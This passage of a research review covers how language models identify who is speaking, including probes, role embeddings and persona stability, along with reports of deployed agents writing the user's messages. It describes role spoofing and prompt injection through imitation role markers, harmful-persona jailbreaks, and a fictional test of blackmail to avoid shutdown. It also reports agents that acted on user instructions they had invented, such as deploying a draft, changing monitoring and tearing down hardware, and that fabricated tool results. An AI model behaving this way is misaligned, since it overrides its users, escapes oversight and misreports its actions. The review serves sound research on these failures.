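Pan and colleagues then fine-tuned the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on several public datasets. Preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse replies, increased both models' lean towards the user with both datasets. SFT on three sets of worked solutions to maths and science problems, two of them with long reasoning traces, reduced it.

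They conclude that preference training causes the lean. That fits the results, and Nguyen similarly found that OLMo's preference for harmless user turns appeared in the same stage of training. But every preference run used one training method and every reasoning run used another, so the method and the data changed together. They also didn't run SFT on ordinary chat replies. Both starting models had already been through SFT and preference training, so the experiment can't show how much of their original lean came from each.

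The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the loss mask either. Pan and colleagues mention different masks for different roles as one reason to expect a bias, but don't vary the mask. They trained with LLaMA-Factory, which excludes prompts from the loss by default, so the SFT runs probably had no loss on user turns. If so, SFT can change how a model uses users' statements without training it to write them.

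In a more targeted experiment, the researchers easily shifted the model's lean towards one speaker or the other. For each conflict between the speakers, they marked the assistant's value as the better answer and the user's as the worse one, or the reverse. Training on these pairs moved the score in the intended direction, and training on pairs about letters also changed the answers about colours. Scores on maths, general knowledge and instruction following barely changed.

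The effect also carried over to debates. In one set of 1,848 conversations, a user and an assistant defend different philosophical positions, and the model then chooses between those two and a third. In another set of 1,500, they argue about policy or facts, with the sides and the order reversed in half of the conversations. In both sets, models trained to repeat the assistant's numbers or colours sided with the assistant more often, and models trained the other way sided with the user more often. The training used a few thousand examples about letters or household objects. A dataset whose replies usually accept users' corrections might accidentally teach a model to side with users in arguments too.

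This lean differs from sycophancy, which means flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy. Most tests of sycophancy state only the user's opinion, usually on a real subject, so a model may agree because of social pressure, because it has no other information, or because it already held that view. Here both speakers provide the same amount of information and neither is right. A dataset designed to reduce sycophancy lowered the lean only slightly, which also suggests that the two are partly separate. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) keeps an answer fixed, changes only who endorses it, and concludes that deferring to an outside source and agreeing with a user are not interchangeable.

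### Reading the speaker from a model's internal state

The test with conflicting values assumes that the model can tell who said what. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines how models represent the speaker internally. In real conversations, text under the user's tag also sounds like a user, so a probe trained on such conversations could learn the style and ignore the tag. The researchers therefore put each of 250 passages of web text under five different tags: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool.

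They trained a probe to identify the tag from the model's internal state h at each token of the passage:

P(role r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ_s exp(w_s · h + b_s)

The probe learns the vectors w and the numbers b, and the sum covers all the roles. Because the words are identical under every tag, the probe can learn only how the tag changes the model's state.

Ye and colleagues then applied the probe to a conversation about growing tomatoes with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning had an average reasoning score of 85%. When they removed all the tags, the score was 83%. When they put the whole conversation inside a single user message, the reasoning score was 85% and the user score was only 2%. The text's style affected the model's state in the same direction as the reasoning tag does, and it outweighed the user tag.

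The test was repeated on four models with 200 conversations, this time with everything inside a tool message. If the tag determined the model's representation of the speaker, the scores in the third and fifth columns would be close to zero.

| Model | User's text, user score with correct tag | Same text in a tool message | Assistant's text, assistant score with correct tag | Same text in a tool message |
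|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 96.8% | 85.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 92.7% | 90.4% |

"Style" here has a broad meaning. The conversations kept their order, so a question followed by an answer could also show who was speaking. Formatting details matter too. In gpt-oss-20b's template, reasoning starts directly after a marker, with no space before the first word. "The" is a common first word there, and it raised the reasoning score by itself when it had no leading space, but not when it had one.

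For system text, position mattered more than style. Ye and colleagues inserted gpt-oss-20b's standard system message, correctly tagged, at the hundredth token of a scrambled conversation. The message's system score was about 5%, while untagged text at the very beginning scored close to 100%. System messages nearly always come first in training data, so a model can learn to recognise them by their position.

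In the tomato conversation, the assistant's replies scored 92% assistant and 1% user even inside the user message. This fits the earlier suggestion that loss on user turns would affect the assistant most when users write like one, because the model would then be trained in a state much like the one it has when it writes a reply. The risk would then be greatest with synthetic users. This is only an inference from the probe scores, since Ye and colleagues didn't train any of the models.

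### Whether the model uses what the probe detects

A common objection to probes is that information can be present in a model's state without affecting what the model does. The probe might detect a by-product of the writing style while something else determines whose instruction the model follows.

Ye and colleagues reply that their probe also predicts behaviour. They gave gpt-oss-20b 160 prompts in which the system message and the user gave conflicting instructions, and recorded the model's state before it wrote anything. The ratio of the probe's system score to its user score predicted which instruction the model would follow with an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for prompt length. AUC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The probe's scores also predicted the outcome of their security tests.

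Predicting a model's behaviour from its internal state does not show that the state causes the behaviour. An independent researcher who tried to settle the question on a home computer reported that no clear answer was possible. The best causal evidence comes from editing the internal state and seeing the behaviour change, as Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*

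They placed 150 neutral descriptions, without "I", "you" or any instruction, in an assistant, user or system message. For each description they measured the distances D between the model's internal states under the three tags and calculated

R = D_user,system / ((D_assistant,user + D_assistant,system) / 2)

A small ratio R means the model represents the same text differently under the assistant's tag than under the other two tags. Thirteen of 25 open models set the assistant's message apart, by a criterion based on R. Seven of those 13 could also identify it as their own. None of the other 12 could, although developers had trained all 12 on chat templates.

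In six of the seven models that recognised their own messages, the researchers replaced each layer's values along eight of its thousands of directions with the values for the same text in a user message. The models then attributed the assistant's message to themselves at most 7% of the time. The reverse edit made every model claim some user messages, though the size of the effect varied widely. Random edits of the same size did much less. The fitted edits also affected the models' play in a guessing game where the right move depends on who wrote an earlier message, although the researchers never asked the models who wrote it. At least some models therefore act on an internal mark of who is speaking.

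Li and colleagues used neutral text, which gives no clue to who is speaking, so their results don't conflict with the finding that style outweighs the tag. The mark can also depend on a minor feature of the template. Qwen3.8-27B's template adds an empty reasoning block to earlier assistant messages. When the model answered without reasoning, removing that block reduced how often it recognised its own messages from 79% to 10%. Two earlier Qwen models with the same architecture had no such mark, so the difference must come from training. Li and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning on agent tasks is the cause, but they haven't tested this.

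Other experiments that change only the tag confirm that it affects behaviour. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) finds that changing the role tag around a byte-identical passage affects whether a model explicitly points out an error. In *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), gpt-oss models followed a developer's instruction about 88% of the time when it came last in a real developer message, but only 54% to 63% of the time when the same text came last in a user message with a written label. Qwen 3 models mostly followed whichever instruction came later, so the effect of a tag evidently differs between model families.

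### Why ordinary conversations leave the choice open

A model could identify speakers perfectly from the most recent role tag, because only the software can insert real tags. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2026) shows that a two-layer transformer can do this. But in ordinary training data, a model can identify speakers almost as well from writing style, so relying on the tag instead lowers the loss only slightly.

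Suppose that a model combines the two kinds of evidence by adding them:

log-odds that a user wrote the message = t + Σ_i log [P_user(x_i) / P_assistant(x_i)]

Here t is the weight of the tag, and each word x_i adds a little evidence. Suppose a user tag raises the odds that the user wrote the message from even to 150 to 1, and each word of an assistant-like message lowers them by 10%. After 100 words, the odds are about 250 to 1 that the assistant wrote it. A long enough message can outweigh a tag of any fixed weight. To prevent this, the model would have to ignore the words entirely whenever a tag is present, and normal conversations rarely teach that.

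Edelman and colleagues trained a toy model to see how it would learn to tell who is speaking. They first trained it on conversations that mostly had no role tags, then fine-tuned it on clean conversations with correct tags and loss only on the assistant's messages. The model handled normal conversations almost perfectly, but when a tool message contained words typical of a user, it responded as if a user had written them. Fine-tuning with correct tags and a correct loss mask had not taught it to rely on the tags.

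Large models rely on several cues at once to judge who is speaking. The same researchers combined the text of several messages into one and asked models whether a particular part came from a tool. In a separate test, they took random web text, which gives no stylistic clue, and surrounded it with ordinary characters that imitate role markers. The imitation markers often misled Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, but content hardly ever did. Content misled OpenAI's GPT-5.4 more than the markers did.

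Fine-tuning meant to teach models to distinguish roles can also teach them shortcuts. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) describes models trained to treat system text as instructions and user text as data. These models often relied on the type of task and on how close the text was to the beginning of the input. Adding training examples that broke one of these patterns helped only partly, and the researchers describe the process as repeated patching.

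The loss mask may affect how well models represent user turns, but it's unclear whether masking those turns helps or hurts. Ye and colleagues argue that it helps, because the internal states there aren't trained to predict the user's next word and can specialise in representing the message. Experiments with prompt-loss weights cast some doubt on this, since models trained with some loss on the prompt often scored higher, but the benchmarks didn't test whether a model could identify speakers. Running the role probe on two models that differ only in their loss mask would be a more direct test.

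### Marking the speaker on every token

A role tag appears once, at the start of a message, and the model has to carry the information forward. Role embeddings supply it again at every token. A language model first converts each token x_i into a list of numbers, E(x_i). In *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024), the model adds a second learned list for the role r_i:

e_i = E(x_i) + S(r_i)

The four default roles are system, user, data and output. The software sets them, so writing in a different style can't change them. The paper reports average gains of up to 15.75% and 18.68% in robust accuracy on two benchmarks that require the model to ignore misplaced or lower-priority instructions, and up to 4.1% on AlpacaEval. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) extends the method with another set of learned role vectors that feed a later part of the model.

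*ASIDE* (2025) marks only the difference between instructions and data. It applies a fixed rotation to the embedding of every data token, so "delete" in a document enters the model as a different list of numbers from "delete" in an instruction. The rotation preserves the distances between data tokens, and the model doesn't have to learn a second embedding for every word. *The Illusion of Role Separation* instead changes the position numbers that tell a model where each token is. If the last system token has position k, the first user token gets k + 1 + d instead of k + 1, which leaves an artificial gap between them. Compared with standard SFT, this made the models rely less on a token's closeness to the beginning of the input and preserved their performance on ordinary data.

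If style still predicts the speaker throughout training, a model can get a low loss while making little use of a clearer signal such as a role embedding, just as it can with a tag. Base models have also been trained on vast amounts of text in which style is the only clue to who is speaking, before developers add the new signal. Edelman and colleagues point out that the published tests of such methods don't include imitation role markers, and one researcher who tried similar designs in 2026 described the early gains as small.

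### Training on text whose style and tag disagree

Training examples can make the role tag necessary for identifying the speaker by pairing it with a style typical of another role. For example, a tool message might contain text that sounds like a user, while the target reply still treats it as tool output. A model that relies on style then has a higher loss than one that relies on the tag. The defensive fine-tuning against planted commands uses a similar idea.

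In Edelman and colleagues' toy model, this training fixed the errors caused by misleading content, but the model began to fail on imitation role tags, which it had previously ignored. It had switched from relying on the words to relying on anything that looked like a role tag, and the new examples did not train it to distinguish real tags from imitations.

They found a similar limit in Qwen3.5-27B. Before fine-tuning, it misidentified the speaker when given either misleading content or imitation markers. After fine-tuning on misleading content, it did very well on new examples of misleading content. Its accuracy also rose to 36.2% on a few types of imitation marker, but it didn't improve on imitations of Qwen's own format. Fine-tuning on imitation markers worked well for new imitations but didn't improve accuracy on misleading content.

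Developers can also check for role confusion while the model runs, because the software always has the true role of each message. Edelman and colleagues trained a probe on artificial conversations filled with random tokens, then compared the role it detected with the true one. This comparison almost perfectly separated normal conversations from those in which the model had mistaken tool text for user text. The check doesn't fix the confusion, but it works without retraining the model.

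The gains from fine-tuning Qwen also concern only the model's answers when asked who sent a message. Li and colleagues found that two of the models that could correctly name a message's author still failed to use that information in the guessing game. A model could therefore learn to name the speaker without changing whose instructions it follows, so developers also need to test its behaviour.

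## Whether trained character holds across formats and long conversations

A model can tell speakers apart perfectly and still change character between conversations. Researchers can separately measure three parts of persona stability, or how well a model keeps its character: whether it shows the same traits in a new format, such as an email instead of a chat reply; whether it still shows them late in a conversation; and whether it keeps the role its prompt assigns when the other speaker has a different one.

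To show that the format of training data makes a character unstable, researchers have to train models on data in different formats and compare how stable the character is in each model. Tests of finished models can show that a character slips, but the cause could also be pretraining, reinforcement learning or the test itself.

### An open recipe for training character

Companies that train an assistant's character rarely publish the data. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) released all of its data. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B on each of 11 personas, such as sarcastic, remorseful, poetic and loving. For each persona, they wrote a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements. One statement for the humorous persona begins "I am not afraid to gently tease".

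The first stage is a form of context distillation. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers a set of user messages in character, with the constitution in its system prompt. The model in training answers the same messages without the constitution. Preference training then makes the in-character replies more likely and the plain ones less likely. The researchers leave the system prompt out of the training examples, so each example is one user message and one reply.

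The second stage is SFT on 12,000 texts in which the model describes or talks to itself. For 10,000 of these, the model answers ten prompts 1,000 times each. The prompts include requests for a diary entry about its values and a letter to an earlier version of itself. The nonchalant version of Llama explained its name as "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". These examples also have no system prompt.

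The other 2,000 texts are ten-turn conversations between the model and a copy of itself. Before each turn, the software swaps the user and assistant roles in the history, so the model always writes as the assistant. Unlike in ordinary chat data, the same character writes both sides, so even computing loss on the user turns would teach the model little that conflicts with the persona. Because such conversations are unusual, the researchers keep a system prompt in these examples that tells the model it is talking to another instance of itself.

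Maiya and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the persona behind a reply, then added instructions such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY" to the user's messages. On average, the personas of fully trained models remained easier to recognise than those of models given only the first stage of training, only a system prompt, or only a persona vector added to their internal activations.

In another test, the original model answers the user's first message in its ordinary voice, and the trained model then responds to "Tell me more". The scores below are F1 averaged over the personas, where 1 means the classifier always identifies the right persona.

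| Model | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

After the first stage alone, one ordinary reply in the conversation history was often enough to make the model revert to the ordinary assistant's character. The second stage largely prevented this, perhaps because it contains the recipe's only long conversations. But it also adds 10,000 self-descriptions and considerable extra training, and the researchers didn't test these three changes separately.

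### The same characters in a tool-use task

In May 2026, a researcher tested the released models on a task unlike anything in their character training. Each model received a long system prompt listing tools, then a user's task. It called tools and read simulated results until it sent an email. The researcher then ran the original classifier on the body of that email to predict the persona. The test covered ten of the personas, leaving out a deliberately misaligned one.

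On ordinary chat replies, the average F1 was 0.94 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.91 for Gemma. On the emails, it was between 0.29 and 0.55, compared with about 0.09 for guessing. The researcher presented the chat scores as a replication of Maiya and colleagues' results in the table above. The scores are close, but the replication isn't exact, because the new scores come from first replies and the old ones from the harder follow-up test.

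One reader objected that the email itself might have caused the drop, because a model writing on someone's behalf may hold back its own character, as a sarcastic secretary would. The researcher then removed the tool-use material from the system prompt and asked the models only to draft the email. Most of the drop came from the tool-use setting, and a smaller part from the email. A classifier trained on chat replies might also be bad at reading emails, but that would not explain the effect of the tool-use setting, because the classifier read emails both with and without the tool-use material.

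The tool-use setting still combines several changes: a longer prompt, more turns, structured tool calls and a task that demands attention. Any of these could weaken the character.

The test also can't show that chat-only training data caused the drop, because none of the models had character training with tools. Comparing the training stages gives a hint, though. On emails, the original models scored about the same as guessing, models with only the first stage scored 0.18 to 0.26, and fully trained models scored 0.29 to 0.55. Neither stage included tool use, yet adding the second helped the character carry over to emails.

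### Adding tools to the training data

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, changed the training data to find out why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional tests with tools. In one test, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers mostly blame gaps in the models' safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tools.

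In one experiment, researchers added tool definitions to chat exercises used for reinforcement learning and made the system prompts longer and more varied. They left the user's messages unchanged, and the tools were never useful. Models trained on a mixture that included the altered exercises improved faster on the tool-use tests, by a small but significant margin. This is fairly direct evidence that the text around a request affects how far the trained behaviour spreads. However, the experiment used reinforcement learning rather than SFT, and it changed the tools and the system prompts together. Some of the new system prompts also included a justification for the harmful request, which changes the exercise's content as well as its format.

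Their SFT experiments suggest the opposite. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 took a harmful action after fine-tuning on different data, averaged over three tool-use tests.

| Added training data | Tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Tool-use dilemmas, with replies that avoid the harmful action | 30 million | 15% |
| Tool-use dilemmas, with replies written under an ethical system prompt and trained without it | About 30 million | About 3% |
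| More data of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Chats in which a user faces a dilemma and asks for advice | 3 million | About 1% |
| Such chats, without a final rewrite of the replies | – | 19% |

Training on ordinary good replies to the tool-use dilemmas helped only a little, even though the dilemmas closely resembled the tests. The advice chats worked as well as a tool-use dataset 28 times larger, although they involved no tools and the dilemma was the user's rather than the model's. The reasons the replies gave for a choice mattered far more than whether the format matched the tests. Anthropic also reported in 2026 that fine-tuning on simple one-turn chats could improve behaviour in complex tool-use tests, provided the model had first trained on its model spec, a document that sets out how it should behave.

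Training in a chat format can therefore affect tool use. This is consistent with the email result, because avoiding blackmail is a different kind of trait from sounding sarcastic, and dropping the sarcasm may be appropriate at work. Claude Sonnet 4 is also far more capable than the small models in the email test, and had already learned to use tools.

Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more in a test about sabotaging research when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Some of its good behaviour seems to depend on being called Claude.

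### Training with one template and deploying with another

A mismatch between training and use can also help if it keeps an unwanted effect of fine-tuning from appearing. Researchers already knew that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken a chat model's refusals. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested whether the weakening depends on the prompt template. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on school maths problems, with or without Meta's recommended safety prompt, then tested each version with and without the prompt on new maths problems and 400 harmful requests.

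| Safety prompt in training | Safety prompt in the test | Maths problems solved | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | No | 20.3% | 2.8% |
| No fine-tuning | Yes | 6.5% | 0% |
| No | No | 33.4% | 11.0% |
| No | Yes | 30.0% | 1.1% |
| Yes | No | 31.6% | 6.8% |
| Yes | Yes | 33.5% | 18.1% |

Using the safety prompt in both training and testing gave the worst result. One plausible reason is that the prompt used to come before refusals, but in the maths data it always came before a full answer, so it stopped being a cue to refuse. Lyu and colleagues recommend leaving the safety prompt out of the fine-tuning data and adding it when the model is deployed. This also worked for GPT-3.5 Turbo, where harmful replies fell from 27.0% with the prompt in both training and testing to 4.5% with the prompt only in testing. Training with one safety prompt and testing with a different one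 still left the models noticeably less safe.

The same experiment shows that a template can confine useful learning too. With a template that lacked Llama's usual markers around the user's message, the fine-tuned model solved 34.0% of the maths problems and gave harmful replies 57.5% of the time. When the researchers tested this model with the usual markers, it gave harmful replies 4.9% of the time but solved only 21.3% of the problems, about as many as before fine-tuning. The result depends on the template, however, because with another one that lacked the markers, nearly all of the gain in maths carried over.

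Lyu and colleagues didn't know why some learning carries over between prompt templates and some doesn't. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour under every prompt. If so, training should change the model's behaviour everywhere when the training prompt brings out a persona close to the default, but mostly under that prompt when it brings out a very different one.

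They trained 120 models, one for each combination of two starting models, four behaviours (such as mentioning goblins or flattering the user) and 15 system prompts. For each, they measured how narrowly the behaviour had spread:

Δ = B(training prompt) − average of B(other prompts)

B is the strength of the behaviour under a given prompt, which for most behaviours is how often it occurs. If a model mentions goblins in 90% of replies under its training prompt and 30% under other prompts, Δ is 60 points. Before training, the researchers also measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal state from its state with no added system prompt. Prompts that moved it further led to narrower learning, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

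To find where in the template the behaviour depended on the training, they restored the original model's internal states at selected tokens in the fine-tuned models. Restoring the states at the system prompt and the opening of the user's turn did most to remove behaviours that had stayed narrow, while restoring them at the role tag that opens the assistant's turn did more to remove behaviours that had spread widely. That tag is the same in every conversation, so a behaviour that depends on it can appear under any system prompt.

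Zhao and colleagues followed up these correlations with an intervention. They first used ordinary web text to train a model to answer under a "playful" prompt as it would with no system prompt, then taught it a new behaviour under the playful prompt. The behaviour spread more widely than it did without the first step. For flattery, Δ fell from 26.0 to 5.6 points. Training the model to answer under the playful prompt as it would under an "amnesiac" one also lowered Δ, to 14.0, so some of the effect isn't specific to the default persona.

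The prompt at test time also affects how much of the trained behavior appears. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B without an added system prompt to accept harmful requests. It accepted all of them when tested the same way, but only 26.2% when tested with a safety prompt. A safety prompt that was absent from training can therefore suppress much of what the model learned, as in the experiments of Lyu and colleagues, but not all.

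A behaviour can also fail to spread simply because the model hasn't learned it well. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured this across topics rather than formats. They trained five models to give unsafe or flattering answers on one topic and tested them on others. If p is the rate of such answers on the training topic and q the rate on another topic, the results roughly followed a line:

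Φ⁻¹(q) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and about 84% becomes 1. For each pair of topics, models of different families and sizes fell near the same line, and changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved them along it. Weaker training therefore reduced the trait's spread mainly by reducing how much the model learned, so comparisons between training formats need to use models that show the trait equally often in the format they trained on. Weak training can't explain the low email scores, because the same models were easy to recognise in chat.

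### Drift in long conversations

To measure how a character changes during a conversation, researchers need a scale. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, built one from the internal activity of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They asked each model to play 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and to answer 240 questions in each role under five different system prompts. A judge model removed replies that were out of character. The researchers averaged the model's internal activity over the remaining replies for each role, and did the same for replies in which the model behaved normally. The axis is the difference:

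v = (average for the normal assistant) − (average over the roles)

A high position along v means the model's state resembles its usual state as an assistant. When the researchers pushed models towards the other end, the models more readily gave themselves human names and life stories. At the extreme, some began to write in a mystical style.

At least part of the axis existed before fine-tuning. When the researchers pushed base models towards the assistant end, the models more often continued "My job is to" as a therapist or consultant would. This fits the persona selection model.

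Lu and colleagues then had three other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed near the assistant end during coding and writing tasks. They moved well away from it when the user discussed emotional problems as if in therapy, or pressed the model about its nature and awareness. In one conversation, the user came to believe that Qwen was becoming conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality."

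Conversation length may not be the main cause of the drift. The model's position depended mostly on the user's latest message, whose content explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Messages tend to become more personal as a therapy-like conversation goes on, and this alone would look like gradual drift. In another conversation, Qwen began by playing a broker of illegal insider information, and ordinary how-to questions brought it back to the assistant's usual range. It then refused a harmful request about half the time, after consistently answering earlier ones.

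The further a model was from the assistant end of the axis in one reply, the more likely it was to answer a harmful question in the next, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Distance wasn't the only factor, because the "demon" character gave more harmful answers than the "angel" character even though both were about equally far from the assistant end.

To limit the movement, the researchers set a minimum position τ and corrected the model's internal state h whenever it fell below that minimum:

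h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

The term ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along the axis, with v scaled to length 1. Suppose τ is 5. If the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the correction adds 2v and brings the position up to 5. If the position is 7, nothing changes. The researchers call this activation capping and apply it at several neighbouring layers.

The researchers tested capping on prompts that give the model a harmful persona to get harmful answers. Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time. With the best settings, capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering their overall scores on tests of maths, knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose those settings using the same tests, so the figure may be somewhat optimistic. When they replayed the troubling conversations with capping, Qwen no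 longer encouraged the user's delusion, and Llama recognised signs of suicidal thinking that it had missed before.

All the users in these conversations were simulated, and none of the models reasoned before answering. The researchers also didn't train any models, so their results can't show whether short or uniform training conversations make drift more likely. The researchers suggest tracking how different training data moves a model along the axis, which would test this directly.

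### Keeping a role opposite another agent

In *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025), a customer agent negotiates with a seller agent over a hotel room, a car or business supplies. Each agent has its own instructions, tools and private goals. The researchers counted a conversation as "echoing" if one agent dropped its role and began speaking for the other side, as when a customer agent starts offering the hotel's packages. They used GPT-4o to classify the transcripts, and its labels matched those of human reviewers on 91% of a sample.

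Over more than 2,500 conversations, including some between a doctor and a patient, the rate of echoing varied greatly between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64% to 73% of negotiations, depending on the setting, and GPT-5 in 2% to 10%. GPT-4o echoed in 58% of car sales but only 17% of supply negotiations. Model size didn't predict the rate well, since the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 had rates of about 12% and 9%. Models that reasoned before each reply echoed only slightly less, at an average of 32.8% compared with 37.7% for those that didn't. Because 93% of all conversations still ended in a completed deal, a developer who checked only for completion would miss the problem.

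Agents that show "echoing" may be returning to the role they know best rather than copying their partners, as the name suggests. Both agents write in the assistant's turn, and an assistant normally serves customers. Customer agents lost their role more often than seller agents, which fits this explanation better than copying, because copying should affect both sides equally. Assistants prompted to play users make a similar mistake in the simulations of Naous and colleagues. Shekkizhar and colleagues also suspect that training data contains more examples of the business's side. Their comparison isn't quite even, though, because they tested 22 configurations of customer agents and only three of seller agents.

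Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, which the researchers connect with weakening attention to the original instructions. But the conversations lasted only about nine turns, so the agents were also closing the deal at that point. The stage of the negotiation could matter as much as its length.

The most effective remedy required each agent to fill in two fields for every message, first a short description of its own role and then the text. The description works like a role tag that the model writes itself, with more detail than "assistant". Echoing fell to 9% on average, but the researchers could test this only on GPT and Claude Sonnet models because the Gemini models had technical problems with the format. That average excludes Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the highest rates without the remedy, so comparing 9% with the average for all models overstates the improvement. Stronger instructions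 to represent only the customer were less effective and left Gemini 2.5 Flash in the same high range.

### Which experiments changed the training data

The evidence about training data is much better for changes of format than for long conversations or assigned roles.

| Work | What differed in training | What the test changed |
|---|---|---|
| Maiya and colleagues | Whether self-descriptions and self-conversations followed the first stage | Instructions to drop the character; an ordinary first reply |
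| Email test of the same models | No new training | Chat or tool use |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Tools and system prompts; the content of replies | Tool-use dilemmas |
| Lyu and colleagues | Prompt template | Prompt template |
| Zhao and colleagues | System prompt; earlier training | System prompt |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Topic, training settings and which layers changed | Topic |
| Lu and colleagues | Nothing | Subject and length of the conversation |
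| Shekkizhar and colleagues | Nothing | Model, task, instructions and reply format |

Lyu et al. and Zhao et al. link instability to the format of training data most clearly, because they kept the task the same and changed the text around it. None of these experiments compared different loss masks, so they can't show whether training a model to predict its prompts makes its character less stable.

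For long conversations, researchers could train two models on the same replies, taken from dialogues in which the assistant keeps one character for 15 turns. The first model's training data would include the full history before each reply, and the second's would include only the user's latest message, which would have to make sense on its own. If the second model lost the character sooner in new conversations, the cause would be the missing history in its training data. Repeating both runs with loss on the user's turns would also test the effect of masking those turns.

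## Reports of deployed assistants writing the user's messages

Since 2024, users and developers have reported deployed assistants that wrote the user's side of a conversation, and some then acted on what they had written. Some commenters concluded that a developer had trained the model without masking the loss on user turns. That is possible, but other explanations fit most details of the cases at least as well.

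### The reported cases

OpenAI described an early case in its August 2024 system card for GPT-4o. During testing, the model occasionally imitated the voice of the person talking to it. In one recording, it shouts "No!" and continues in a voice much like the tester's. OpenAI trained the model to use preset voices and added a classifier that ends the conversation if the output voice differs from them. These measures work regardless of why the model imitated the speaker, so they don't help identify the cause.

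Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental, a preview model Google released in early 2025, did something similar in text. In *Geimni 2.0 Pro Experimental Generating next User Prompt*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user describes asking the model questions about a document it hadn't seen. The model answered them, then wrote the user's next message, which offered to provide the document and included an invented text. A second user had seen the same behaviour and told the model to write only its own responses and then stop, which helped somewhat.

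The reports about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, are more worrying because the agent can run commands on the user's computer. *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (Dwyer, 2026) describes two cases from late January. In the first, Dwyer asked for the five worst errors in a draft article. Claude listed five typos, then wrote "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It published the draft with the typos, and when Dwyer questioned this, it insisted that the message had come from Dwyer. In the second, Claude asked whether to repeat an incomplete search for cheap flights, then answered as Dwyer that the results were enough and that "I" would check the missing routes manually.

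That spring, two researchers reported similar behaviour with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. They were using Claude Code to monitor training runs in a loop. Between checks, it sometimes wrote a request to change the monitoring, beginning with "Human:", and then made the change.

In another user's log, from Opus 4.6 in late March, Claude asked whether to commit its work (save it to the project's history). The software then reported that a background agent had finished. Claude next wrote "Yes, please commit" and a request to change a default setting. The user interrupted, and Claude agreed that the user hadn't written that message.

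Dwyer collected further cases in a second post, *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026). In one, Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too", referring to an expensive AI processor, and then attributed the instruction to the user.

The problem also occurs outside Claude Code. In *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, a report on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user describes a session with Opus 4.7 on 27 May 2026. The agent offered options A, B and C. A message in Chinese choosing B then appeared, and the agent went ahead, although the user had sent nothing.

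*Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026) is a second-hand account of a Claude Code bug report, written by someone who sells a handbook on such failures. When the software cancelled some of a group of tool calls, the model invented the missing output and also a user instruction.

### Unfinished messages to Claude Opus 5

In late July 2026, people found a related failure they could trigger on demand. If a message to Claude Opus 5 ended as if more text should follow, for example with "see the below" and a dash, the model often continued the message instead of answering it.

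Austin's Nerdy Things (2026), in *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -”*, reports 649 calls to the model through Amazon's Bedrock service and 720 through Anthropic's own. Claude ran the tests and drafted the analysis, and an OpenAI model checked the statistics. A message of three dashes, which mark a divider in the Markdown text format, often produced a whole story or essay. Two dashes, which have no such meaning, got a reply that the message looked empty.

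The model was continuing the user's exact text. When a message ended with the line "layout: post", some replies began with "_id" or "_title", turning the user's last word into a longer field name. A leftover piece of Anthropic's template couldn't produce text that fitted the user's last word so closely. But when ordinary prose broke off mid-word, the model said in all 12 calls that the message seemed cut off.

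The system prompt made a large difference. Without one, the model responded to three dashes with a document in 7 to 10 of every 12 calls. With "You are a helpful assistant.", it still wrote a document in 9 of 12 calls when it answered directly, but in only 1 of 12 when it could reason first. When the system prompt explained that Claude was chatting with a user through a messaging interface, the model wrote no documents in 24 calls, although a true rate of up to about 12% is compatible with that result.

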